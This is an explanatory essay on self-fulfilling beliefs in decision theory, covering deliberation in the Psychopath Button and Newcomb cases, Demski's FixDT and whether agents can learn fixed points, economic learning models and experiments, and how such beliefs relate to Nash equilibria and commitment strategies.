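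They also point out that an agent with the disputed credences is easy to describe. Suppose a man's phone predicts his choices from his purchases and restaurant bookings. If we count the man and his phone as one agent, this agent has credences about choices the man is still making. Whether agents in general can have such credences therefore depends partly on what we count as an agent.

If Spohn and Levi are right, the traveller has no credence about whether she will take the train while she deliberates, so she has none to choose. The proof that she should take the train still holds, but p has to stand for a plan, not a belief. The number that controls the robot's motor would likewise be an instruction, which the robot could use to predict its own movements. If Joyce is right, deliberating agents do have the credences that the proposal requires.

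Liu and Price's diagnosis makes this difference less important for actions, but the difference weakens a possible defense of wishful thinking, which is that we choose a belief whenever we choose an action, so there is nothing strange about choosing to trust a pill. That follows only if an intention is a belief in the same sense as the patient's trust. The patient can't give herself a credence of 0.9 in a cure just by intending to recover. If intentions are only somewhat like beliefs, our ability to form them at will is poor evidence that we can choose our other beliefs.

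### Deliberating your way to a belief

In Joyce's model, the traveller reaches a belief about her action step by step, instead of comparing all the fixed points and choosing the best. A precursor of this approach is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of *ratifiability*. An action is ratifiable if it still looks best when you suppose you have finally decided on it. Brian Skyrms developed a more detailed theory of how an agent's credences change as she deliberates, and Arntzenius's deliberational decision theory draws heavily on it.

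Deliberation can also end at a fixed point, but it is a fixed point of the agent's updating rule, not of the response function f. This rule sets her next credence according to how good each action looks given her present credence. Suppose the traveller's credence that she will take the train is 0.3. This is a fixed point of f, because with that credence she would take the train with probability 0.3. But it is not a fixed point of her updating rule, because the train looks better than the bus, so she raises her credence. She stops only when she is certain that she will take the train. In this case, both methods lead to the same action.

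They can differ in the Psychopath Button, a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. If he is not a psychopath, pressing it is worth 10 to him. If he is one, pressing it kills him too, which is worth −100. Not pressing is worth 0. In Arntzenius's version, Johnny has a credence of only 0.01 that he is a psychopath. But he thinks there is a 0.9 probability that he is one if he presses the button, and no chance that he is if he doesn't.

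Under causal decision theory, pressing looks good at first, with an expected utility of 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. But if Johnny becomes certain that he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and the expected utility of pressing drops to −89. If he becomes certain that he won't press, he is also certain that he isn't a psychopath, so pressing has an expected utility of 10. Neither action is ratifiable, because whichever he decides on, the other looks better. Arntzenius objects that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision.

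His solution is for Johnny to change his mind gradually. If q is his credence that he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9q, and pressing looks worth

10 − 99q.

When q is 0.05, pressing looks worth about 5, so Johnny raises q. When q is 0.2, pressing looks worth about −10, so he lowers it. He can settle only where pressing and not pressing look equally good, which is where q is 10/99, or about 0.10. (Arntzenius gives 10/110, but his own figures lead to 10/99.)

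Arntzenius tentatively treats a mixed decision as just the credences a person has in her possible actions at the end of rational deliberation. His theory therefore evaluates what Johnny believes he will do, and does not tell him whether to press. Arntzenius admits that this is odd, but he finds the usual view, in which a person decides to act with certain probabilities, no better. People rarely have a suitable chance device, and someone who had one would face a different decision, about how to set it.

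The best fixed point rule gives Johnny different advice depending on how we understand f. On an *evidential* reading, his credence that he will press counts as evidence about whether he is a psychopath, and if he presses with probability q, his expected utility is −89q. On a *causal* reading, his probability of being a psychopath stays at 0.01 because nothing he believes now can affect it, and his expected utility is 8.9q.

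| Credence that he will press | How good pressing looks from there | Expected utility, evidential reading | Expected utility, causal reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10/99 | 0 | −9.0 | 0.9 |
| 1/2 | −39.5 | −44.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | −89 | −89 | 8.9 |

So the best fixed point on the evidential reading is certainty that he won't press, and on the causal reading it is certainty that he will, but deliberation doesn't stop at either.

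The evidential reading better fits the reason for wanting a fixed point, which is that your credences should still look right once you take account of having them. On the causal reading, Johnny would end up certain that he will press the button and 99% sure that he isn't a psychopath, although he regards pressing as strong evidence that he is one. The evidential reading has a problem too. When Johnny is certain that he won't press, pressing looks like a safe way to gain 10. A defender can reply that acting on that thought would remove Johnny's reason for believing that pressing was safe.

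When deliberation stops, both actions look worth 0, so Johnny might think that his situation is worth 0. But if he presses with a probability of 10/99, and 90% of the people who press in such a situation are psychopaths, his expected utility is about −9. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many cases of this kind, Arntzenius and the philosopher David Wallace's defence of mixed decisions depends on calculating expected utility incorrectly. He tentatively prefers a proposal by Joyce, which also involves gradual deliberation.

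Philosophers disagree about whether the Psychopath Button calls for a new theory. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that it adds nothing to the case against causal decision theory beyond what Newcomb's problem already supplied. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) defends causal decision theory against the example. Bales (2020) holds that the force of Egan's objection depends on which options a decision theory should evaluate and on what intentions are. What Johnny ought to do may therefore depend on whether we choose actions, intentions or beliefs.

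Newcomb's problem shows that the choice between the two readings of f matters even when an action is ratifiable. In Arntzenius's version, Mary may take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. Box A contains $10 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time predicted that she would take only A, and otherwise it is empty. If p is the probability that she takes only A, her expected utility on the evidential reading is 9p + 2(1 − p), so she should be certain that she will take only A. On the causal reading, taking both boxes is always worth $1 more than taking only A. Arntzenius's causal version of deliberation also leads her to take both.

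So although the best fixed point rule recovers expected utility maximisation, it doesn't settle the dispute about which expected utility to maximise. Arntzenius argues for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who shares Mary's goals and can see inside the boxes, but may only advise her. Whatever he sees, he will advise her to take both, and Mary knows this before he looks. It is hard to explain why she should ignore the advice of someone who shares her goals and knows more than she does.

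The two methods can also disagree when deliberation has several stopping points. Suppose you may open a red box or a blue one, and a perfectly reliable predictor has put money in the box she foresaw you would open, $10 if it is the red box and $6 if it is the blue one. If your credence that you will open the red box is q, the red box looks worth 10q and the blue one 6(1 − q). These are equal when q is 0.375. If you start at 0.4, the red box looks slightly better, and you deliberate until you are certain you will open it. If you start at 0.3, you end up certain that you will open the blue box, and get $4 less. On the evidential reading, the best fixed point rule selects the red box wherever you start.

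Arntzenius calls it a bit unfortunate for an ideally rational person to end up with less because of the credences she started with. He also doubts that such a person would need to deliberate at all, since that would mean her initial credences were wrong. He therefore uses deliberation only to show that stopping points exist, and adds the requirement that a rational person be at a stopping point with the highest utility. His theory then selects the red box too, because it also chooses the best of several self-consistent beliefs. But it chooses only among stopping points, so it still can't recommend that Johnny be certain he won't press the button.

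## Can an agent learn which of its beliefs make themselves true?

The best fixed point rule assumes that a believer knows her response function f. An engineer could tell a robot in advance how its motor responds to its credences, but Demski would like the robot to learn this for itself. In *FixDT*, the post that sets out his decision theory, he explains why the robot may be unable to.

The patient with the pill can't learn f just by fitting a curve to credences and the chances they produce, because she sees only whether she recovers, not the chance of recovery. If she takes the pill for many bouts of the same illness and keeps her credence steady, her recovery rate will approach the chance at that credence, but she won't see how often she would have recovered at a different one. If she follows FixDT, she holds only credences that she already takes to be fixed points, so she gathers no evidence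 about f at any others.

### An error that no evidence corrects

Suppose the patient has two hypotheses about the pill. One is the true response function f. The other is h(x) = (x + 0.1)/2, which puts her chance of a cure halfway between her credence x and 0.1. She gives them equal weight, so her overall view is the average of the two.

| Credence in a cure | True hypothesis f | False hypothesis h | Her overall view |
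| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Above 0.1, the chance of recovery on her overall view is always lower than her credence, so the fixed points at 0.5 and 0.9 have disappeared. Under FixDT she must hold the only one left, 0.1. At that credence f and h both predict that she will recover 10% of the time, and she does recover that often. Evidence shifts weight between two hypotheses only when they predict different things, so she can take the pill a thousand times without becoming any less confident in h. This is discouraging because learning is usually easy when the true hypothesis is among those considered from the start, as it was here.

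The false hypothesis h has this effect only if she gives it a fair amount of weight. If she gives it a weight of 0.2, her overall view has another fixed point at about 0.81, and the best fixed point rule selects it. Her true chance is then 0.9, while h predicts 0.46. Her recoveries soon provide strong evidence against h, and as it loses weight her credence rises to 0.9. The upper fixed point disappears when the weight of h passes 0.4, so whether she learns the truth depends on the weights she starts with.

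Demski divides the problem into two parts. The agent can't reward a hypothesis for correctly identifying a fixed point, because at a fixed point the hypothesis recommends no correction that could prove right or wrong. The agent also can't punish a hypothesis for wrongly ruling out a fixed point that the agent never visits. He compares the second problem to a known weakness of *futarchy*, a proposal for choosing policies by prediction markets. Traders who dislike a policy can bet heavily that it would turn out badly. If this stops the government from adopting the policy, the market refunds their bets and nobody tests the prediction. Demski thinks that Caspar Oesterheld's work on decision markets may offer the best remedy for futarchy, but he has no proposal for combining it with FixDT.

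### Fixed points that attract and fixed points that repel

Some fixed points are easier to learn than others, depending on whether they attract or repel nearby credences. The slope of f tells us which they do. Suppose f has a fixed point at a, where its slope is s, and the agent's credence is slightly too high, at a + d. The chance is then about a + sd. If s is between 0 and 1, the chance is closer to a than the credence is, so the fixed point attracts. If s is above 1, the chance is further from a than the credence is, so the fixed point repels. (When the slope is negative, the result depends on how large the corrections are.)

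A patient who kept correcting a hunch about the pill would end up at 0.1 or 0.9. The pill's response function is flat at those two values, so nearby beliefs move toward them, but its slope is 2 at 0.5, so nearby beliefs move away from it.

Demski thinks an agent may be able to learn the attracting fixed points of f even if it can't learn all of f. When the agent's credence is close to an attracting fixed point, the hypotheses that pull it closer make better predictions and gain weight, while near a repelling fixed point such hypotheses make worse predictions and lose weight. This helps only once the credence is close, and the patient who gives h equal weight never gets near enough to the attracting fixed point at 0.9.

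An agent that learns only the attracting fixed points could also lose a lot, because the best fixed point may be a repelling one. Suppose the chance that a robot's motor turns on depends on the robot's credence that it will, along a curve with an attracting fixed point at 1/2 and repelling ones at 0 and 1. The robot could learn to leave the motor to chance, but not to turn it on or off.

Demski considers two remedies from *active inference*, a theory on which an agent moves by predicting its own movements, and its predictions lean towards success. One is to build "friendly actuators", which shift the agent's credence towards the better outcome before acting on it. If running the motor is better than leaving it off, the motor might run with a probability halfway between the robot's credence and 1. The only fixed point is then 1, and it is attracting because the slope is 1/2. The robot could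 no longer learn to make a worse choice, but it has no need to. Demski objects that the motor now needs information about which outcome is better. In that case, designers might as well build the motor to take the best action given the robot's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory.

The other remedy is to shift the credences, as the news network did when it published figures 10% below its honest estimates of bank runs. Each week's estimate was then 0.945 times the previous one instead of 1.05 times, so the fixed point at zero runs changed from repelling to attracting. But the network had to give up honest forecasts, and the remedy worked only while viewers didn't correct for the shift.

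### Learning which switch you control

In a review that appears with *FixDT*, Vanessa Kosoy asks what is so bad about staying with the attracting fixed points. She sketches how an agent restricted to them could learn what it controls. The agent repeatedly observes two systems, which we can picture as switches A and B. It controls one, and the other is up or down at random, like a fair coin. It doesn't know which is which, and starts by giving the two possibilities equal weight. If it controls a switch and has a credence x that the switch will be up, the chance that it will be up is

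f(x) = 1/2 + (1/2)∛(2x − 1).

This curve has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1. Its slope is 1/3 at both ends, so 0 and 1 attract. At 1/2 the curve is vertical, so 1/2 repels.

Suppose the agent wants both switches up and in fact controls A. Since it is unsure which switch it controls, the highest accurate credence it can have in each switch being up is about 0.68. If it holds this credence, A is up about 85% of the time and B only 50%. This difference is evidence that it controls A. Once it is 90% confident that it does, its credence that A will be up can rise to about 0.93, while its credence that B will be up falls back to about 0.52. The agent therefore gains more control over A as it becomes surer that A is the switch it controls.

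If we replace the cube root with a cube, 0 and 1 repel and 1/2 attracts. As long as the agent has any doubt about which switch it controls, its only accurate credence for each is 1/2. Both hypotheses then predict two fair coins, so the agent never learns which switch it controls.

Kosoy's sketch supports Demski's guess about attracting fixed points, but it covers only one example with two well-chosen hypotheses, neither of which behaves like h. Demski also warns that his case for pessimism is "not a formal impossibility proof".

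### Would it help to explore?

One reader replied to Demski that every agent faces this problem. Perhaps doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between your toes would turn the world into a utopia. You will never find out, because you have no reason to try it, and we don't usually count this against a decision theory.

Demski largely accepted the comparison, but he added that exploration can confirm a fixed point the agent doesn't already believe in only if the agent tries credences it regards as inaccurate. A person can try a handstand while fully expecting nothing to happen, but to test a credence of 0.9, the patient would have to be 90% confident of a cure while her own overall view put the chance at 70%.

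The reader answered that an agent's results at some credences can change its view of credences it hasn't tried. If the agent finds that its credences get pushed outwards all around some region, there must be a repelling fixed point inside, which the agent can search for. Demski doubted that an agent could stay at such a point, because the hypotheses that hold it there would earn nothing on average and eventually lose their influence through bad luck. The reader replied that hypotheses denying the fixed point would predict wrongly there and so lose weight themselves, but the exchange did not settle the matter.

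The patient would need to hold a credence of 0.9 only briefly to reject the false hypothesis h, which predicts a 50% recovery rate at that credence, because she would recover 90% of the time. Her difficulty is reaching that credence. But if a doctor's records showed that people who trusted the pill recovered 90% of the time, she could reject h without ever having trusted the pill herself. She would need to assume that she responds to the pill as they do, and that their trust did not come from already being likely to recover.

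### How economists treat the same problem

Economists have studied a related kind of learning since the 1980s. Farmers decide how much to plant before they know what their crop will sell for, so the price depends partly on what they expect it to be. Let x be the expected price and f(x) the average price that results. Economists call a fixed point of f a *rational expectations equilibrium*. They ask whether people who don't know f will reach such an equilibrium by forecasting from past prices.

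Suppose f is a straight line with slope b, and farmers forecast the average of the n prices they have seen so far. If their forecast is too high by d, the next price will on average differ from the equilibrium by bd. Adding that price to the record moves the forecast by 1/(n + 1) of the gap between the two, so the new error is on average

d × (1 − (1 − b)/(n + 1)).

If b is above 1, the multiplier is always above 1, so the error grows. If b is below 1, the multiplier is between 0 and 1 once n is large enough, so the error shrinks. The corrections get smaller as n grows, but the error still approaches zero because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit.

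Random variation in prices does not change this conclusion. As Evans and McGough (2020), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, explain, Bray and Savin proved in 1986 that such learning converges with probability 1 if the slope is below 1. A more general method, which Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent published in 1989, also shows that it converges with probability 0 if the slope is above 1. Because each correction is smaller than the last, the noise averages out and the forecast comes to follow the equation

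dx/dτ = f(x) − x,

where τ is a measure of time that slows down as the corrections shrink. The forecast rises where the graph of f is above the diagonal and falls where it is below. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja helped to develop this into a general test called *E-stability*, short for expectational stability.

QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* states that, under suitable conditions, learning can settle only on beliefs that are fixed points. The theorems also require the estimates to stay within bounds. When there are several fixed points, convergence to any one of them is guaranteed only locally, because a run of unusual results can move a learner from one to another.

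These theorems are much firmer than anything yet available for FixDT, but they describe a less ambitious learner. As QuantEcon points out, the farmers treat the market as fixed while their own learning changes it. They don't know other fixed points exist, and they don't choose the best one. A patient who used her past recovery rate as her credence would likewise end up near 0.1 or 0.9, depending on her early luck. The 2026 theorem about forecasting methods with vanishing regret has the same limitation. A patient whose credence is 0.1 has almost no regret, because no other fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on the results she saw.

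### Small corrections and large jumps

A learner could instead replace her forecast x with f(x) all at once, as the violinist did when she reasoned from 1 to 0.8 to 0.7. Each replacement multiplies the error by b, so the error shrinks only if b is between −1 and 1, whereas averaging has no lower limit on b.

Suppose the equilibrium price of a crop is 100 and the slope is −1.5, because farmers who expect a high price plant so much that the price collapses. If they expect 110, the price is 85. If they then expect 85, the price is 122.5, and if they then expect 122.5, the price is 66.25. Each error is larger than the last. But if each new forecast is the average of their first forecast and all the prices they have seen since, their forecasts are 110, 97.5 and about 99.6, which quickly approach 100.

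A learner might also move a fixed share g of the way from x to f(x) each time. Each move multiplies the error by 1 − g(1 − b), so the error shrinks if b is between 1 − 2/g and 1. The lower limit is −1 for a full jump (g = 1) and −19 if g is 0.1. In Promotion, where the slope is exactly −1, a woman who starts at 0.9 and makes full jumps will alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. If she moves halfway, she reaches 0.5 in one step.

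People seem to behave more like gradual learners. *Selection Dynamics, Asymptotic Stability, and Adaptive Behavior* (van Huyck, Cook and Battalio, 1994) used a laboratory experiment to compare a model in which players jump to the best response with one in which they adjust slowly. The slow-adjustment model predicted the outcomes more accurately.

### When every belief confirms itself

The slope test is inconclusive when the slope is exactly 1, as in Leap. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Farmer and Bouchaud, 2020) examines a similar case, in which the probability of an event equals the average of many people's credences in it. If these people live for ever and update by Bayes' rule, their average credence converges, but to a different value each time the process runs.

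They compare this to the Pólya urn, which starts with one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The jumper in Leap would follow this process if he made many jumps, survived his falls, and set his credence to his success rate, starting the count with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If his credence settled at 0.7, he would succeed in about 70% of his later jumps. By a standard result about the urn, his record would have the same statistical pattern as that of a jumper whose chance of success was fixed from the start at some unknown value. So he couldn't tell from the record alone that his belief was making itself true. To find out, he would have to hold a credence that his record didn't support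 and see whether his success rate followed it.

Learning may also never settle if people give more weight to recent events. Farmer and Bouchaud show that with an S-shaped response function, beliefs then stay near one attracting fixed point for a long time and occasionally switch to the other. Suppose the patient moves her credence a tenth of the way towards 1 after each recovery and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each failure. Starting from 0.9, six failures in a row would take her credence below 0.5, after which the response function would tend to pull it down to 0.1. The chance that her next six attempts all fail is about 1 in 38,000. If she moved a fifth of the way each time, three failures in a row would be enough, and the chance of that is about 1 in 290.

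### Forecasting markets in the laboratory

To see how people learn when their forecasts affect the outcome, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, ran an experiment in Amsterdam with 78 people, mostly students. They divided them into 13 markets of six. In each of 50 periods, everyone forecast the next price, and a computer then calculated it from the average forecast m:

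- in six markets with negative feedback, the price was 60 − (20/21)(m − 60);
- in seven markets with positive feedback, it was 60 + (20/21)(m − 60).

The computer added a small random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Participants saw past prices and their own forecasts, but not the formula or anyone else's forecasts. They earned up to half a euro for each forecast, depending on its accuracy.

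Both kinds of market have a single fixed point, at 60. If the average forecast is 50 instead, the price is about 69.5 with negative feedback and 50.5 with positive feedback. With positive feedback, the forecasters are wrong by only 0.5, no more than the usual random variation.

With negative feedback, the price usually settled near 60 before the tenth period. With positive feedback, participants agreed much sooner, but on the wrong price, which then drifted slowly above and below 60. In some of these markets, it was still unclear after 50 periods whether the price would settle. Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, describes forecasts under positive feedback as almost self-fulfilling. Participants in both kinds of market generally earned close to the maximum.

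The slope is 20/21 with positive feedback and −20/21 with negative feedback, so theory predicts convergence in both cases, whether people forecast the average of all past prices or just the last price. But convergence can be extremely slow when the slope is close to 1. With positive feedback, averaging would leave about 85% of the original error after 50 periods, while using the last price would leave about 9%. With negative feedback, averaging would remove nearly all of the error in one step.

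Many participants did neither. Hommes explains the results with a model in which people switch between simple forecasting rules depending on how well each has done recently. With positive feedback, rules that extend the latest trend do well, because a forecast that the price will rise helps to raise it. People following these rules push the price past 60 and keep it oscillating. With negative feedback, the same rules do badly and people abandon them.

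Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games*, also report that prices in positive feedback experiments approach equilibrium very slowly, if at all, whereas choices in repeated number guessing games usually converge quickly. In a common version of the guessing game, the player closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. The feedback is positive there too, but its slope is only 2/3. Ten full jumps would leave less than 2% of the original error, compared with about 61% when the slope is 20/21.

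## Why would a player randomise, and do these beliefs yield Nash equilibria?

The traveller choosing between a train and a bus had no reason to act at random, because nobody was responding to how likely she was to take the train. In a game, an opponent may respond to how likely you are to make each choice. In *matching pennies*, you and an opponent choose heads or tails at the same time. You win a dollar from him if you both choose the same side, and otherwise he wins a dollar from you.

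A *pure strategy* is a single action, such as heads. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action, such as 0.7 to heads and 0.3 to tails. A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the other players' strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever sides the players choose, the loser would have won by choosing the other side. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

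### An opponent who knows your probabilities

Suppose you act as you believe you will act, so if your credence that you will play heads is p, you play heads with probability p. Your opponent knows p but can't see which side you have chosen. If p is above 1/2, his best response is tails. You then win with probability 1 − p and lose with probability p, so your expected payoff is 1 − 2p. If p is below 1/2, he plays heads and your expected payoff is 2p − 1. We can write both results as

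−|2p − 1|,

where the bars mean the size of a number without its sign. If you are certain that you will play heads, you lose a dollar every time. At a credence of 0.7 you lose 40 cents on average, and at 1/2 you break even.

Every credence is a fixed point here, and the best one is 1/2. AlexMennen uses this kind of reasoning to explain why people play mixed strategies. If the players' strategies are common knowledge, changing your beliefs about your own actions also changes what the other players expect you to do, and so how they play. So a belief about yourself can be worth having because of how others react to it.

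Whether randomising helps you depends on what your opponent knows. If he could see which side you had chosen, you would lose every time and randomising would be pointless. Suppose instead that you play heads with probability p, and that he knows nothing about p and plays heads with a fixed probability q. Your expected payoff is then (2p − 1)(2q − 1). When q is 0.6, this is highest if you always play heads, and when q is 1/2, it is zero whatever you do, so you never need to randomise against an opponent who doesn't react to your probabilities.

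If your opponent plays heads half the time, you do just as well by always playing heads as by tossing a coin, so it is unclear why you should toss the coin, as the equilibrium requires.

### Acting on a belief or reconsidering it

To apply the best fixed point rule to a game, we need a response function, which depends on what a player does after settling on a belief about her own action. A *committed* player chooses each action with the probability she gave it. A *reconsidering* player works out how her opponent will respond to that belief, then plays whatever is best against that response.

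Suppose a reconsidering player of matching pennies has credence 0.7 that she will play heads. Her opponent will play tails, so she would do better to play tails too, and the chance that she plays heads is 0. If her credence is 0.3, her opponent will play heads, and the chance that she plays heads is 1. So her response function is 1 below 1/2 and 0 above it, like the probabilistic liar's. But at exactly 1/2 her opponent is indifferent, so he may toss a coin. If he does, she is indifferent too, and may play heads with any probability. So the graph of her response function already includes the vertical line that we had to add to the liar's, and this line meets the diagonal at 1/2.

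Committed and reconsidering players therefore both end up with a credence of 1/2. A committed player's credence would be accurate whatever it was, but she would lose money with any credence other than 1/2. A reconsidering player ends up there because 1/2 is her only accurate credence.

In any two-player game, the fixed points of a reconsidering player are exactly the strategies she could play in a Nash equilibrium. If a mixed strategy s is a fixed point, her opponent has some best response t to s, and s is a best response to t, so s and t are an equilibrium. Conversely, if s and t are an equilibrium and her opponent answers s with t, she has no reason to move away from s.

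### Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists

Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that a reconsidering player always has a fixed point when there are finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies.

Take any list of mixed strategies, one for each player. Nash says that a new list *counters* the old one if each player's new strategy is a best response to the other players' old strategies. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself. Now consider the function that takes each list and returns the set of all lists that counter it. Kakutani's theorem, which AlexMennen used to repair the liar's graph, guarantees a fixed point if this function meets its conditions:

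- The possible lists form a convex and compact region, for the same reasons as joint distributions do.
- At least one list counters any given list, because one of a player's finitely many pure strategies must do at least as well as the rest.
- The set of countering lists is convex. If heads and tails are both best responses, so is any mixture of them, because its expected payoff is an average of theirs.
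- The graph includes its boundary. Suppose some lists approach P, and lists that counter them approach Q. Payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so if no strategy does better at any stage, none does better in the limit, and Q counters P.

So some list counters itself. The proof depends on mixed strategies. If players could use only pure ones, the possible lists would be separate points instead of a convex region, and matching pennies would have no equilibrium.

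Nash (1951) points out that an equilibrium strategy uses only pure strategies that are best responses. This makes mixed equilibria easier to find, because each player's probabilities must make his opponent indifferent between the actions the opponent mixes.

### Testing AlexMennen's claim about Nash equilibria

AlexMennen claims, without proof, that if a player picks her best fixed point knowing that her opponent will give a best response, the two of them will end up in her favourite Nash equilibrium. This is true for a reconsidering player, because all her fixed points are equilibrium strategies and she picks the one with the highest payoff.

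*Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (Larrouy and Lecouteux 2017) discusses a version of the Stag Hunt that can illustrate this. Two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 3. If only one does, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2. If neither does, each gets 1. Suppose one hunter picks a fixed point and the other responds to it. The picker's credence that she will hunt the stag would be accurate at 0, 1/2 or 1, and her expected payoffs would be 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively, so she should be certain that she will hunt the stag.

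The claim can fail for a committed player. In the game below, Row chooses up or down and Column chooses left or right. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up is better for Row whatever Column does, and Column's best response to up is left. So the only equilibrium is up and left, where Row gets 2. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) uses this game, with each of Row's payoffs lower by 1, to show how much a player can gain by committing to a strategy.

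Let d be Row's credence that she will play down. Column expects 1 − d from left and d from right, so he plays left if d is below 1/2 and right if it is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2 he is indifferent, and we can assume for now that he then plays right, which is better for Row.

| Row's credence in down | Column's response | Row's payoff if she is committed | Her payoff if she switched to up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
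| 0 | left | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | left | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | right | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | right | 3.4 | 4 |
| 1 | right | 3 | 4 |

If Row is committed, every credence in down is a fixed point and the best is 1/2, which gives her 3.5. The resulting play is not a Nash equilibrium, because she would get 4 by switching to up. Neither AlexMennen nor Conitzer draws this conclusion, but it follows from applying the best fixed point rule to Conitzer's game. If Row is reconsidering, she plays up whatever her credence, so her response function is constant and her only accurate credence in down is 0. AlexMennen's claim is then true, but Row gets only 2.

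AlexMennen's explanation of why a player would randomise seems to require a committed player, who gains from a belief because others react to it, but the claim about Nash equilibria requires a reconsidering one. The two parts of the argument are consistent only in games where both kinds of player do the same thing.

The assumption about ties matters too. If Column played left when indifferent, Row would get only 1.5 at a credence of 1/2. She would get 3.49 at 0.51 and 3.499 at 0.501. She could always do slightly better by moving closer to 1/2, so she would have no best fixed point.

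### When is it better to be committed?

A committed player's best fixed point is her *commitment strategy*, the strategy she would pick if the other player saw it before choosing a best response. Economists also call it the Stackelberg strategy, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued in 1934 that a firm gains by fixing its output before its rival does.

In the earlier example of two firms, one owner raised her profit from 16 to 18 because a false belief led her to produce 6. A committed owner could earn the same 18 without a false belief if she were certain, correctly, that she would produce 6, and her rival knew it.

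von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that commitment doesn't make a player worse off in a two-player game. Conitzer gives the intuition. Take any Nash equilibrium and suppose Row commits to her part of it. Every action that Column might have taken in the equilibrium is still a best response. If he breaks ties in her favour, or if she can adjust her probabilities slightly to give him a reason to, she gets at least as much as before. If she can't count on either, her possible payoffs form a range, but that range is still at least as favourable as the corresponding range for Nash equilibria. Row also does at least as well as in any *correlated* equilibrium, in which the players act on signals from a shared source, such as a traffic light.

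In some games, commitment gives no advantage. Matching pennies is a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Conitzer shows that commitment strategies and Nash equilibrium strategies are the same in two-player zero-sum games. He also reports a 2011 result about games in which a defender guards targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. Under a minor assumption, every commitment strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

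The Stag Hunt belongs to another such group. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that if a committed player's best strategy is pure, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the other player's best response. The theorem covers two-player games with finitely many actions and no coincidental ties. We can see why by supposing that it were false, so that Row had a better reply to Column's response. She could then move a little probability to that reply. A small enough change wouldn't alter Column's response, so she would gain, and her original strategy would not have been best. Since commitment also gives her at least as much as any equilibrium, this equilibrium must be the best one for her, as AlexMennen claimed. (The argument does not apply to the two firms, because the rival adjusts his output to every small change in hers.)

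Commitment strategies are also easier to calculate. In 2006 Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method that takes each of Column's actions in turn and finds Row's best mixture among those to which that action is a best response. It then picks the one that gives her the most. In the game above, Column plays left only if d is at most 1/2, and Row's best choice in that range is d = 0, which gives her 2. He plays right only if d is at least 1/2, and her best choice in that range is d = 1/2, which gives her 3.5. Computers can do this quickly even for large games.

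No comparably fast method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium, let alone a good one. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in which the players' expected payoffs add up to more than a given number is *NP-complete*, so computer scientists generally believe that no efficient method for it exists. FixDT assumes that an agent can search through all her fixed points. In large games, that assumption may be much more realistic for a committed agent than for a reconsidering one.

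### Can a belief bind you?

Row gets 3.5 only if her belief that she will mix evenly determines what she does. Conitzer notes that simply announcing that she will play down would not help her, because she would always gain 1 by playing up instead, and Column, expecting this, would play left. A private belief has the same problem. If Row believes that she will mix evenly and that Column will play right, she can see that playing up would give her 4. If she is free to do so, her belief about what she will do is inaccurate.

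An engineer could remove that freedom by connecting a robot's motor directly to its credence. People usually can't do this to themselves, as the toxin puzzle suggests, because they can think again before they act.

Column must also be able to learn Row's credence without seeing her action. This can happen when a player acts repeatedly. For example, a burglar who watches a building for months may learn how often a guard checks each door, but not which door she will check tonight. Conitzer mentions that commitment strategies have been applied directly in security, including at Los Angeles airport. The guard has to keep to her probabilities even on nights when she would rather check the most valuable door. An employer could ensure this by making her follow a randomly drawn schedule, but then the schedule, rather than her belief about what she will do, would bind her.

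The reconsidering player is therefore usually the better model of a person making a single choice. Accuracy doesn't settle which model to use, since a committed Row who mixes evenly is right about both her own action and Column's, even though she could do better by acting differently. But if nothing binds her, she can't accurately believe that she will mix evenly.

### Mixed strategies without coin tosses

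If players can reconsider, we still need to explain why anyone would choose heads exactly half the time when every other probability would do just as well. In *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, Harsanyi (1973) gave an explanation in which nobody deliberately randomises. Each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only that player knows.

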